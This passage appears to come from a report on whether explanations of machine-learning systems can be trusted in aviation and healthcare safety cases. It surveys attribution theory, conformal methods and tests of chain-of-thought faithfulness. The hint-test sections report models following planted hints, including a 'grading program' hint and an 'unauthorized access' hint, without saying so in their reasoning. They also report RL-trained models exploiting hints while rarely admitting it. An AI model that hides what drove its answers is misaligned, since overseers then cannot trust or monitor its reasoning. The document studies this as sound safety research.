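- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, which includes those that behave in any chosen way inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually qualify.

The user has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model inside the range, such as rising and falling, by looking at the attribution alone. For any rule the user might follow,

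$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If the question is whether a model's output falls, sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of answering yes when it falls, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of answering no when it rises. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both. The theorem means that no rule can guarantee a better combination than guessing. The proof constructs two models with the same attribution, one whose output falls and one whose output rises.

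The theorem rules out an inference that people commonly draw from the +150, but it does not make the Shapley value itself wrong. There are exceptions when the user knows more about the model. If the model is linear, for example, an attribution does reveal the direction. A guarantee also has to hold for every model in the class, including the worst case, which training might never produce.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested attributions on real networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether they could use the attributions to infer whether the output was sensitive to an input and in which direction the input moved it. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did not do much better on images. They sometimes did on the tabular data, which is closer to the climb-rate network's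 inputs, but nobody could have known beforehand where they would work.

The way out is to decide on the question and then run the model. To find out what a steeper plan would do, the developer can enter 20 planned rates between 1,900 and 2,100 and look at the predictions. For the question of whether the output is sensitive to one input, Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance that *n* random runs detect it:

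$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

*ε* is the smallest change in output that matters, *δ* is how far the input may move, and *L* is the steepest slope the model can have. With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting a change that matters, and the test never raises a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially if inputs can change together. Ten inputs would need an estimated 20,000 runs or so, which is feasible offline but may be too slow for every message a controller receives. The developer also has to know *L*, or at least an upper limit on it.

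The theorem doesn't apply to direct tests because they don't rely on one number per input to recover the model's behaviour. But their results cover only the flight, inputs and range that the developer tried.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about rankings, verified with the proof checker Lean. When inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it puts every pair of inputs in order. If one trained network relies on the aircraft type and the next on the registration, a faithful ranking has to change from one network to the next, so it cannot be stable. The controller's message could avoid the conflict by listing the two inputs as tied, but it would then no longer identify the one the network used.

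### When explanation methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. This can limit how much a developer without time for experiments learns by running several methods and trusting what they agree on. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had met such disagreements in their daily work, and the study found no principled way they resolved them.

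Two methods can disagree without either being in error. For the two-cable model, attributions of (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) are both correct under different definitions of an unknown input. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is true either, since two observational methods would both credit the unused cable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement a training objective, so that developers can choose how much a model's explanations differ. This might produce simpler models that are easier to explain, but agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

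When explanation methods disagree, the disagreement helps the developer decide what to test. If one method attributes a prediction to the aircraft type and another attributes it to the registration, the developer can change each input separately and see which change affects the prediction.

### Models that people can read

It may be better to avoid the problem by using a model that needs no separate explanation. If the developers of the two-cable model publish its formula, "output = second input", nobody has to test whether it uses the first input. A short linear formula or a small decision tree has the same advantage, and for a system with ten inputs, an applicant should at least try one before defending a neural network.

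The approach is harder to apply to large models. Nobody can read a formula with a million terms, and a message that lists only the two main reasons may misrepresent even a readable formula. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore builds faithfulness into training. It calls an attribution faithful if the attribution predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model was trained on inputs altered in these ways. This training addresses the main weakness of deletion tests, because missing inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model. But the definition covers only the stated interventions, and someone still has to measure whether the predictions hold.

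Even a formula that anyone can read may mislead people about the world. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, which can be adapted to aviation. An aircraft's ground speed is its airspeed plus the tailwind, so a model can recover the airspeed exactly by subtracting the tailwind from the ground speed. The weights are 1 and −1, which suggests that both inputs are equally informative about airspeed. But if wind and airspeed are unrelated, the tailwind by itself contains no information about airspeed, and the model uses it only to remove the wind's effect from the ground speed. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

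*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) counts it as a fault when attribution methods give importance to suppressors, and *XAI-TRIS* (2023) builds image benchmarks that penalise it. But if the claim is about the model, giving importance to a suppressor such as the tailwind is correct, because changing it changes the output. A method could therefore score lower on such a benchmark for describing the model accurately, so an applicant who cites a score from one should check which claim the score supports.

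## Explanations written by language models

Nobody can read a large language model's formula, but the model can write out reasons in plain English. Suppose a crew has to divert, and the captain types "I'm thinking of Lyon" while consulting an assistant built on a language model. The assistant recommends Lyon "because it has the longest runway and the best weather". This explanation is clear, relevant and quick to read, but the captain's remark may have determined the recommendation.

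A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the text so far. When it recommends an airport and gives reasons, the same process produces both. Its training text contains many good reasons for choosing airports, so it can cite runway length whether or not runway length affected its choice. Some models write their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. That reasoning can influence the answer, since later tokens depend on it, but so can anything in the prompt.

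Written reasons also have no fixed list of features to score. A tester can replace each of the climb-rate network's ten inputs, but a written reason such as "the best weather" could refer to several reports in the prompt or to none. The tester first has to turn it into a specific claim, for example that swapping two airports' weather reports would change the recommendation.

The same prompt can also produce different answers and different reasons on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is therefore not definitive evidence of faithfulness. A tester has to compare rates over many runs. If the assistant recommends Lyon in 27 of 30 runs with the captain's remark and in 9 of 30 without it, the remark clearly affects the recommendation.

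### Conformal sets for text

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a range for new cases. Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, adapt it to medical questions by reducing the explanation to a list of words from the question:

1. A prompt asks the language model to answer the question and give each word in it an importance score from 0 to 1.
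2. A program keeps every word that scores at least 1 − λ.
3. On *n* calibration questions, for which people have marked the essential words, the program calculates the share of marked words missing from each set.
4. It chooses the smallest λ for which the average share, R̂(λ), satisfies

$$\hat R(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

α is the largest average share of marked words that the developer will let the set miss. With 110 calibration questions and α = 0.45, R̂ can be at most 0.445. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, its set will on average miss at most 45% of the marked words.

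Li and Huai tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on MedMCQA, which has 194,000 multiple-choice questions, and MedExpQA, which has 622 clinical cases. They set α to 0.45 and 0.8, and the measured losses stayed within both limits. With Gemini on MedExpQA, for example, the sets missed 44% of the marked words at the 45% limit. Both limits are loose, guaranteeing only 55% and 20% of the marked words. A second version of the method also allows for typing errors and synonyms in the question, which often pushed the basic version's losses over the limit.

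The guarantee covers agreement with the annotators, who marked the words while looking at a reference explanation and did not examine the model. Li and Huai point out that the guarantee holds however poor the importance scores are. Even random scores would satisfy it, though with larger sets, so meeting the limit does not show that the model used the words. The guarantee also limits only the words missing from a set, so a set containing the whole question would satisfy it.

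In *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhao and Huai (2026) build sets of responses, each with its reasoning and answer. Their program draws up to 16 responses, keeps those the model gives a high enough probability, and stops once the best of them is convincing and its answer is likely given its reasoning. A set fails if none of its responses has both the right answer and acceptable reasoning.

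The program tries many combinations of thresholds on calibration questions and keeps those with convincingly few failures. Suppose the limit α is 30% and there are 1,500 calibration questions. A combination with a true failure rate of 30% would fail on 450 of them on average. It would fail on 400 or fewer, at least 2.8 standard deviations below average, only about once in 400 times. After a correction for trying many combinations, the chosen thresholds are guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − ε over the calibration data, to fail on at most a share α of new questions.

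The tests used two datasets of questions about images, CLEVR-Math for arithmetic and ScienceQA for school science. With the LMM-R1 model and limits of 30%, 40% and 50%, average failure rates stayed below the limit on both datasets. At the 40% limit on CLEVR-Math, a set contained 2.76 responses on average, compared with 5.00 for an earlier method. With ε at 0.2, the method should stay within its limit at least 80% of the time, and it did so 87.5% of the time. The 87.5% figure appears to come from eight runs, so it is only weak confirmation.

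The main weakness is the test for acceptable reasoning. The program accepts reasoning that scores above 0.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Subtract the two red cubes from the seven objects to get five". A response that replaces "red cubes" with "blue spheres" shares ten of the twelve words and scores 0.83, even though it describes the wrong objects. Even a perfect check against the reference would show only that the reasoning is sound, because the reference does not describe what the model computed. The mathematics would also work with a test that changes the input and checks the stated reason, but someone would have to run that experiment for the calibration responses.

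### Confidence stated in words

The assistant might add "I am 90% sure". The model generates that number like any other text, so there may be no calculation behind it, even though it looks like the reliability statement in the controller's message. Li, Zhao and Huai note that methods based on a model's stated confidence have no statistical guarantee.

Early measurements, from 2023, were mixed. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that for chatbots trained with human feedback, stated confidence was often better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers. Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence tended to be too high. These results may not hold for a newer model or a differently worded prompt, so operators have to measure calibration on their own system.

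Operators can check a language model's stated confidence by comparing it with how often its answers are right, as with any reliability statement. If only 75% of the "90% sure" answers are right, operators can display 75% instead.

### Tests that insert a hint

A hint test checks whether a model's written reasoning mentions something known to have changed its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed these hints without mentioning them in their reasoning.

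In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in this experiment acknowledged the hint 25% of the time when it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

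Young extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, including flagships from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint, and then again with each kind of hint, always pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. These are the results for the five kinds of hint that consist of added text:

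| What the hint tells the model | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags on the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

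The overall rate was 69.7%, and models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The number of parameters a model used per token hardly predicted its rate. The captain's remark about Lyon is a social-pressure hint, so the low rates for such hints are a concern for the diversion assistant.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging criterion was broader. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young's companion study, scores the same 10,276 influenced answers in three ways and gets 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with the Claude judge and 97.3% with a method that first searched for keywords. A keyword search cannot distinguish reasoning that only mentions the professor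 from reasoning that acknowledges that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

Chance also affects the count, because Young ran each version of a question only once. Suppose 2% of answers would switch to the hinted option on a rerun without the hint. If 20% switch when the hint is present, about a tenth of the answers counted as influenced would have switched anyway, and reasoning that omits the hint is accurate for them. Repeating each question several times without the hint would measure this error.

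Users may never see the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for mentions of the hint in both the reasoning and the final answer. Of 10,506 cases influenced by the hint, 55.4% mentioned it only in the reasoning and 32.4% mentioned it in both. A crew that reads only the final answer would therefore usually not learn about the hint, even when the reasoning mentions it. An applicant should test the text that the crew will see.

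Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful. Much of the reasoning that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. With more sampling, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. Their distinction is useful, since "the runway is long" can be one real reason among several. But more samples don't help a crew that reads only one. If each response has a 25% chance of mentioning the hint, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight responses will mention it, but a crew that reads one response will still miss it three times out of four. The assistant also wrote "because", which most readers will take to mean that the main reasons follow.

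Hint tests become less informative as models stop following misleading hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's documentation as calling such tests "unworkable on recent, relatively well-aligned models". The post reports that Claude models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Part of the problem is that the tests yield too few cases. If a hint changes 2% of answers, 498 questions yield only about ten cases, and if the reasoning mentions the hint in seven of them, the true rate of mention could be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

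Some tests of faithfulness don't use hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and the researchers found preliminary evidence that a bias towards yes or no produced the answers. The rate was up to 13% for models in commercial use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. A low rate shows only that a model rarely makes this kind of contradiction, and the same Claude model usually did not mention the hints in the 2025 hint study.

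### Predicting answers to related questions

A good explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model says that dolphins swim and explains that "all aquatic animals swim", so the reader expects it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader. For open-ended text such as summaries, an explanation can only narrow down the possible outputs, which makes it harder to score.

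Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted the answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. The related questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

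$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

*A* is the predictors' accuracy, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped. But for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one case GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. It did swerve when the men and women changed places, although the numbers were still equal.

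These results are good evidence that the explanations contain information about the models' behaviour. They are weaker evidence about which input mattered, because inputs that change together in real records also change together in the test. Mayne and colleagues chose real records to avoid impossible cases, such as medically inconsistent patients, but telling apart inputs that change together can require an impossible case, as with the two cables. Even with the best explanations, most of the predictors' errors remained.

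A more direct method is to edit the prompt and see how the response changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this for unexpected behaviour, mostly in real user conversations. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script with a function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. A second language model, used as an investigating agent, identified the parameter names "max" and "min" as a possible cause and renamed them "a" and "b". The error then appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

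Each investigation runs 5 to 15 such edits and costs about one or two dollars with a leading model as investigator. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects but not the investigator's written summary, which they expect to be partly wrong often. They also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped predictors forecast the effect of an edit. Predictors did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

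### Training models to describe themselves

Developers can also train a model to give better explanations, using experiments like these as the answer key. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained copies of a model to predict how the original would respond to two kinds of change. In one, the researchers replaced part of its internal activity with activity from another sentence. In the other, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. They verified each prediction by making the change and running the original model. These are the shares of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were exactly right:

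| Model making the prediction | Internal activity replaced | Hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained scores make the improvement look larger than it is. About half of the hints made no difference, so a rule that always predicted "no change" would probably score around 50% in the last column.

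The team also trained models to describe in words what an internal feature responds to. They tested each description by having a separate program use it to predict where in a text the feature would be active, then comparing the predictions with the real activity. For features kept out of training, the correlation was about 0.45, slightly better than for the reference labels used in training. This still leaves much of the features' activity unexplained.

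Qwen's advantage over Llama in the table suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks, but the evidence conflicts. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B on experiments about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. An applicant does not have to settle the question, because an experiment can verify a description regardless of who wrote it.

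Training a model to write good explanations is harder than training it to answer yes or no. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, models trained to say whether an edit would change their behaviour also improved on hint tests and on a new source of prompts. Training on written explanations, the kind the crew would read, had mixed results. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the specific effects they confidently described were often wrong.

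In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let another model predict its answer to a changed question. For planted hints, this raised the monitoring score by 35 points, where the score combines detecting real influence with avoiding false alarms. For general questions, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement did not carry over to hints that argue against an answer, so success on one kind of hint is poor evidence of success on another.

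A model's explanations can improve without its answers becoming more accurate. *CRoS* (October 2026), which presents a training method, gives examples in which the model works out the correct answer, notes that the question's data tags suggest a different one, and then gives that wrong answer. A user who read that reasoning would at least know to distrust the answer. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often the method works.

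### Which checks can run on live traffic

Some of these checks need only what the system produces in normal use, while others require running the model again on a changed prompt.

| Check | On live messages | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set | The system can build one for each question, at the cost of extra sampling for complete responses | Reference explanations, for calibration and for later checks of coverage |
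| Stated confidence | The operator can log it and compare it with outcomes | Outcomes |
| Mention of a known influence | A program can search the reasoning and the final message for it | A rerun without the influence, to show that it mattered |
| Prediction test | No | Answers to related questions, and readers or models to predict them |
| Trained self-prediction | The system can ask the model whether an edit would change its answer | A rerun with the edit, to verify the prediction |

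The experiments can still use real cases. An operator could draw a random sample of last week's diversion requests and run each through the same version of the assistant 30 times with the captain's remark and 30 times without it. No crew would see the results. If removing the remark often changed the recommendation, but the assistant's explanations had mentioned only runways and weather, the operator would know that they had left out something that mattered.

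## Combining the evidence in a safety argument

The tests in the earlier sections each produce evidence about a different claim, and a safety argument organises that evidence. The argument starts from a claim such as "controllers can safely use this climb-rate message", divides it into narrower claims that evidence can support or refute, and explains how each piece of evidence bears on its claim. A safety case is the written argument with the evidence attached. According to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator also uses claims, arguments and evidence as its structure for explaining AI systems.

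The reasoning is the easiest part to skip, for instance when people offer accurate predictions as evidence that the stated reasons are true.

### Explanations in healthcare safety cases

Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, draw part of a safety argument for a model that advises when to take a patient off a ventilator. Their diagram connects goals (the claims) to evidence through strategies (the reasoning). The evidence includes scores for how important each input is to the model. To support the scores, they cite clinicians' agreement with them and the developers' reasons for choosing the method. The diagram has no goal stating that the scores describe what the model computed.

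Clinicians' agreement supports the claim that these factors matter for patients, and their disagreement can expose a bad model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes a model that learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. This was true in the records because hospitals treat such patients aggressively. A clinician who saw asthma listed as lowering the risk would object. But this safeguard works only if the explanation is faithful. If the method had attributed the low risk to the patient's age, the clinician would have approved and the fault would have stayed in the model. Faithfulness is therefore a premise of the safety argument, whether or not it is stated.

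A newer proposal has the same gap. Software suppliers to England's National Health Service must already keep a hazard log and write a safety case. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) adds five points at which explanations would supply evidence for these documents, from the first search for hazards to surveillance after release. At validation, the explanations should show that the model's reasoning matches clinical expectations. Gigiu also asks for sensitivity and counterfactual checks, which do involve running the model, but they are meant to verify that risk controls work. The framework is conceptual and its example is a simulated sepsis alarm, so nobody yet knows which faults it would catch.

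*Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes Ward and Habli's template for arguing that a model is interpretable enough. The first step is to ask why the project needs interpretability, which is a good place to start because the answer determines which claim needs evidence. For example, a controller who uses the reasons to spot bad input data needs them to be true of the model, while one who wants to learn about aircraft needs them to be true of aircraft.

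### What aviation's own examples validate

In February 2021, while EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network was still exploratory, Krastev wrote a "safety support case" for it, partly to help EASA develop its guidance. EASA published the case's main results in its 2024 concept paper.

The published case contains eighteen safety requirements, all concerning the output or the software's speed and availability. EUROCONTROL's software has to check each prediction against set criteria, detect incorrect ones, and fall back on the older performance tables (known as BADA) when necessary. The case follows the numbering of the 2021 guidance, so it could have addressed EXP-12 and EXP-13, but it addresses no explainability objective. This is probably because EASA puts the system at Level 1A, since the system only makes an existing calculation more precise and people are several steps removed from its output.

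The nearest thing to an explanation is the ranking of candidate inputs that put latitude above aircraft type. EUROCONTROL's developers used permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the flights and measures how much worse the predictions become. These are four of the scores for climbs:

| Input | Importance score |
|---|---|
| Altitude band | 494,469 |
| Planned climb rate | 217,569 |
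| Aircraft type | 95,155 |
| Registration mark | 15,177 |

This is an intervention on a model, and it bears on the worry that the network recognises individual aircraft. Shuffling the type did about six times as much damage as shuffling the registration, so that model apparently relied more on the type. But it had some forty inputs, and the final network has only ten and may use them quite differently. The score for aircraft type has a margin of less than 0.1%, which presumably covers only repeated shuffles of the same model. The scores also give a global ranking, so they are only preliminary evidence for the reasons given for one flight, and the case contains no other evidence for them.

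An assessor would have two concerns even about the accuracy evidence. The developers tested the network on a random 5% of about 370 million samples. The data covered roughly 30,000 flights a day for almost three years, so each flight contributed a dozen or more samples on average. If the developers selected the test set by sample rather than by flight, nearly every test flight was also in the training data, and the network may be less accurate on new flights than the test suggests. EASA also reports that they deleted climb rates above 1,000 feet per minute as unrealistic. Airliners routinely climb faster than that, and the deletion removed only 0.1% of the samples, so the figure is probably a misprint. An assessor would still have to ask about it, because training data limited to slower climbs could not support a prediction of 2,300 feet per minute.

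Another of EASA's examples, a camera system that guides pilots to the runway, does address EXP-17, the 2024 objective on validity, but only by stating that the system estimates its own aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Even after EASA removed uncertainty from the wording of the objective, its example still offered output uncertainty as the evidence. The display provides better support for this explanation. It shows the pilot a close-up of the runway with the corners the network found, so the pilot can see whether they are in the right place. This check works because the system computes its guidance from those corners, so the explanation is an intermediate step of the calculation, and the climb-rate network has no such step.

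EASA may have had little to draw on. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) reported in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking. One of their reviewers was Guillaume Soudain, who wrote EASA's 2024 paper.

Research prototypes for controllers have not filled the gap. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a network to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. At each step, the network scores three actions (turn left by five degrees, turn right by five degrees, or fly straight) and takes the one with the highest score. The explanation is a bar chart showing how sensitive that score is to each input. The team inspected the charts for one sample flight. The zone's coordinates had the longest bars when the aircraft was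 near the zone, and the distance to the target had the longest bar towards the end. They read this as a shift from safety to reaching the goal.

That reading is plausible, but they describe no test of it and no trial with controllers. There are two reasons to doubt it:

- The bars concern the highest score, not the choice between actions. If moving the zone would raise all three scores equally, its bar would be long even though it had no effect on the turn.
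- The zone is always in the middle of the grid. The network could have learned to avoid that place from the aircraft's position alone, without using the zone's coordinates.

The team could help settle the matter by moving the zone in the input and checking whether the aircraft steers around the new location.

### The climb-rate message as a complete case

Suppose again that the prediction goes directly to a controller. The message gives a predicted rate of 2,300 feet per minute, lists aircraft type and planned climb rate as the main reasons, and states that the prediction is within 300 feet per minute on nine flights out of ten. It contains four claims, and each needs its own row in the argument. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

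| Claim | Evidence before release | Evidence from operation | Acceptance threshold | If breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output.** The prediction is rarely far wrong | Errors on whole flights from recent months, kept out of training | Radar climb rates | At most 1% of predictions are wrong by more than 600 | Return to the performance tables |
| **Reliability.** Nine flights in ten come within 300 | A conformal range, tested on 2,000 later flights per group of aircraft types | The latest 2,000 flights in each group | At least 88% within 300 in every group | Remove the statement for that group and recalibrate |
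| **Model.** Type and planned rate drove the prediction | Replacing each input in turn, for 2,000 test messages | The same test on a random sample of logged messages | The named inputs have the two largest effects in at least 99% of messages | Withhold the reasons and keep the prediction |
| **World.** Such aircraft, with such plans, climb faster than the reference flight | Past radar records and the performance tables | The same comparison on new flights | Records and tables agree on the direction for at least 95% of types | Reword the reasons as "the model relied on" |

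The limit is 600 feet per minute because an aircraft that climbs that much slower than predicted is 1,200 feet below its expected height after two minutes, which is more than the usual vertical separation of 1,000 feet. If 70 of 10,000 independent test flights exceed the limit, the true rate is below about 0.85% with 95% confidence, and the claim passes.

For the reliability statement, the threshold is 88% instead of 90% to allow for chance. If the true share is 90% and errors are independent, the share measured over 2,000 flights will fall below 88% about once in 700 tests. If the true share has dropped to 86%, the test will detect the drop more than 99% of the time. Rare aircraft types may never supply 2,000 flights. EASA's example of a tool for spacing aircraft on final approach offers a good solution. The tool uses machine learning only for the aircraft types, airlines and wind conditions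 in which test data show, with enough confidence, that its error rates are acceptable. Otherwise it uses a cautious conventional calculation. The climb-rate system could likewise show no reliability statement for a type until there is enough evidence.

The test of the model claim uses replacement values from, say, 20 real flights. A message passes if no other input has a larger effect than the two it names. Testing ten inputs with values from 20 flights takes 200 runs of the network. EUROCONTROL requires the network to handle up to 100 requests per second, and at that rate testing one message would take about two seconds. That is fast enough to test a nightly sample, but awkward for testing every message.

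Controllers will probably also assume that the reasons are stable, so before release the developers should repeat the calculation with other reference flights and count how often the same two inputs rank highest. This check supplements the replacements but can't substitute for them.

The claim about the world is the hardest to support, and the simplest solution is not to make it. "The model relied mainly on aircraft type and planned climb rate" is a claim about the network alone. Some controllers will still read it as a statement about aircraft, so their training should cover the difference between the two.

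Responses to a breach have drawbacks too. The operator could restore nine-in-ten coverage by widening the range from 300 to 400, but then more pairs of aircraft would look as if they might conflict. *Flight Level Prediction with a Deep Feedforward* describes this trade-off for a safety margin around predicted heights. With a larger margin, the tool misses fewer conflicts but raises more false alarms, which add to controllers' workload and may make them distrust it.

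### How the evidence changes over time

At release, the operator has test errors, a conformal range, and the results of the replacements and repeated explanations, but no outcomes from live use. The argument therefore relies on the assumption that future flights will resemble the test flights.

Outcomes then test that assumption. Suppose 1,812 of the 2,000 test flights in one group (90.6%) came within 300. In the first week of operation, 172 of 200 flights (86%) do. This is only 1.9 standard errors below 90%, so it could be bad luck. If the rate is still 86% after 2,000 flights, or 1,720 flights within 300, luck is no longer a reasonable explanation and the reliability claim has failed.

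Adding the two sets of flights together would be a mistake. The total would be 3,532 out of 4,000, or 88.3%, and the claim would appear to pass. The test flights were good evidence about past traffic, but once the results from recent flights clearly differ, the test flights are of little use for predicting tomorrow's.

Outcomes could disprove an assumption in EUROCONTROL's case in the same way. The case assumes that the network cannot give incorrect predictions for several flights in succession, because testing during development would have revealed such a design fault. If airlines start to climb more gently after the network's release, the predictions could be wrong for flight after flight without any design fault. The operator should therefore monitor this assumption, for instance with an alarm for a run of errors in the same direction.

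Evidence from operation adds less to the model claim, because outcomes cannot refute it and the replacement results remain true of the flights that the developers tested. But live traffic brings unfamiliar combinations of inputs, and the network may respond to different inputs there, so the table includes repeating the replacements on logged messages. The order in which evidence arrives also matters for the decision to release. An applicant can test the stated reasons thoroughly before any controller sees them, so there is little excuse for leaving that test until later.

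### After a model update

Jia and colleagues point out that developers have to generate explanations again when the model changes. The evidence about those explanations also has to be new, but not everything in the safety case is lost. It depends on what changed:

| Change | Claims that need new evidence | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| The developers retrain the network | Output, reliability, model | Radar records and the comparison of aircraft |
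| They recalibrate the range only | Reliability | All tests of the predictions and the reasons |
| They choose new reference flights | Model, world | Output and reliability |
| They reword the message | Any claim that the new wording alters | Measurements that still match the claims |

After retraining, developers can run the new network on the inputs from the recorded flights and compare its predictions with the climb rates that radar measured. This replay can produce thousands of results in an afternoon. The developers must leave out any flights used in the retraining, and be careful with flights on which a controller acted on the old message, because the action may have changed the climb.

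For rare types, replay may be the only practical source of outcomes. If the developers retrain every three months and a type flies twice a week, each version of the network will process about 26 of that type's flights before the next version replaces it.

The records must show exactly which network produced each message. In EUROCONTROL's software, an operator can swap two prediction models, which also swaps their names. A log that recorded only the name would mix the evidence for the two models. Recording a checksum, a short code computed from the model file, is safer because it changes whenever the file does.

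### If something else checks the output

A serious objection to validating explanations is that a false explanation seems harmless if an independent system checks every prediction, and the applicant could spend the money on a better check. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) takes the related position that a model can have properties such as reliability without being explainable, and that the benefits of explanations still need to be proven in practice. EUROCONTROL's case fits this view, since it has output checks, a fallback and no explanations.

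The objection is right about systems like that one, where software applies the check to every output. But the check's independence still matters. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* also describes a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific marks on X-rays. It would have passed a check that used more X-rays from the same hospitals. The asthma model would have passed a comparison with recorded outcomes, because the outcomes contained the same misleading pattern. In aviation, a comparison with the performance tables will catch an impossible climb rate but may well miss one that is wrong by 500.

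The objection is much weaker when a person decides what to check. *What Clinicians Want* (2019) defines explainability partly as something that helps clinicians adjust their trust in a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 predictions are badly wrong and a controller has time to check 200. With no reasons shown, checking at random would find about 10 of the errors. Showing reasons might raise that to 35 if they make the wrong predictions look doubtful, or lower it to 3 if they make them look convincing. The earlier experiments in which explanations made people accept wrong answers more readily suggest that finding fewer errors is a real danger. EASA sees a risk of complacency and over-reliance even in a tool that suggests radio frequencies, where the pilot is supposed to check every suggestion.

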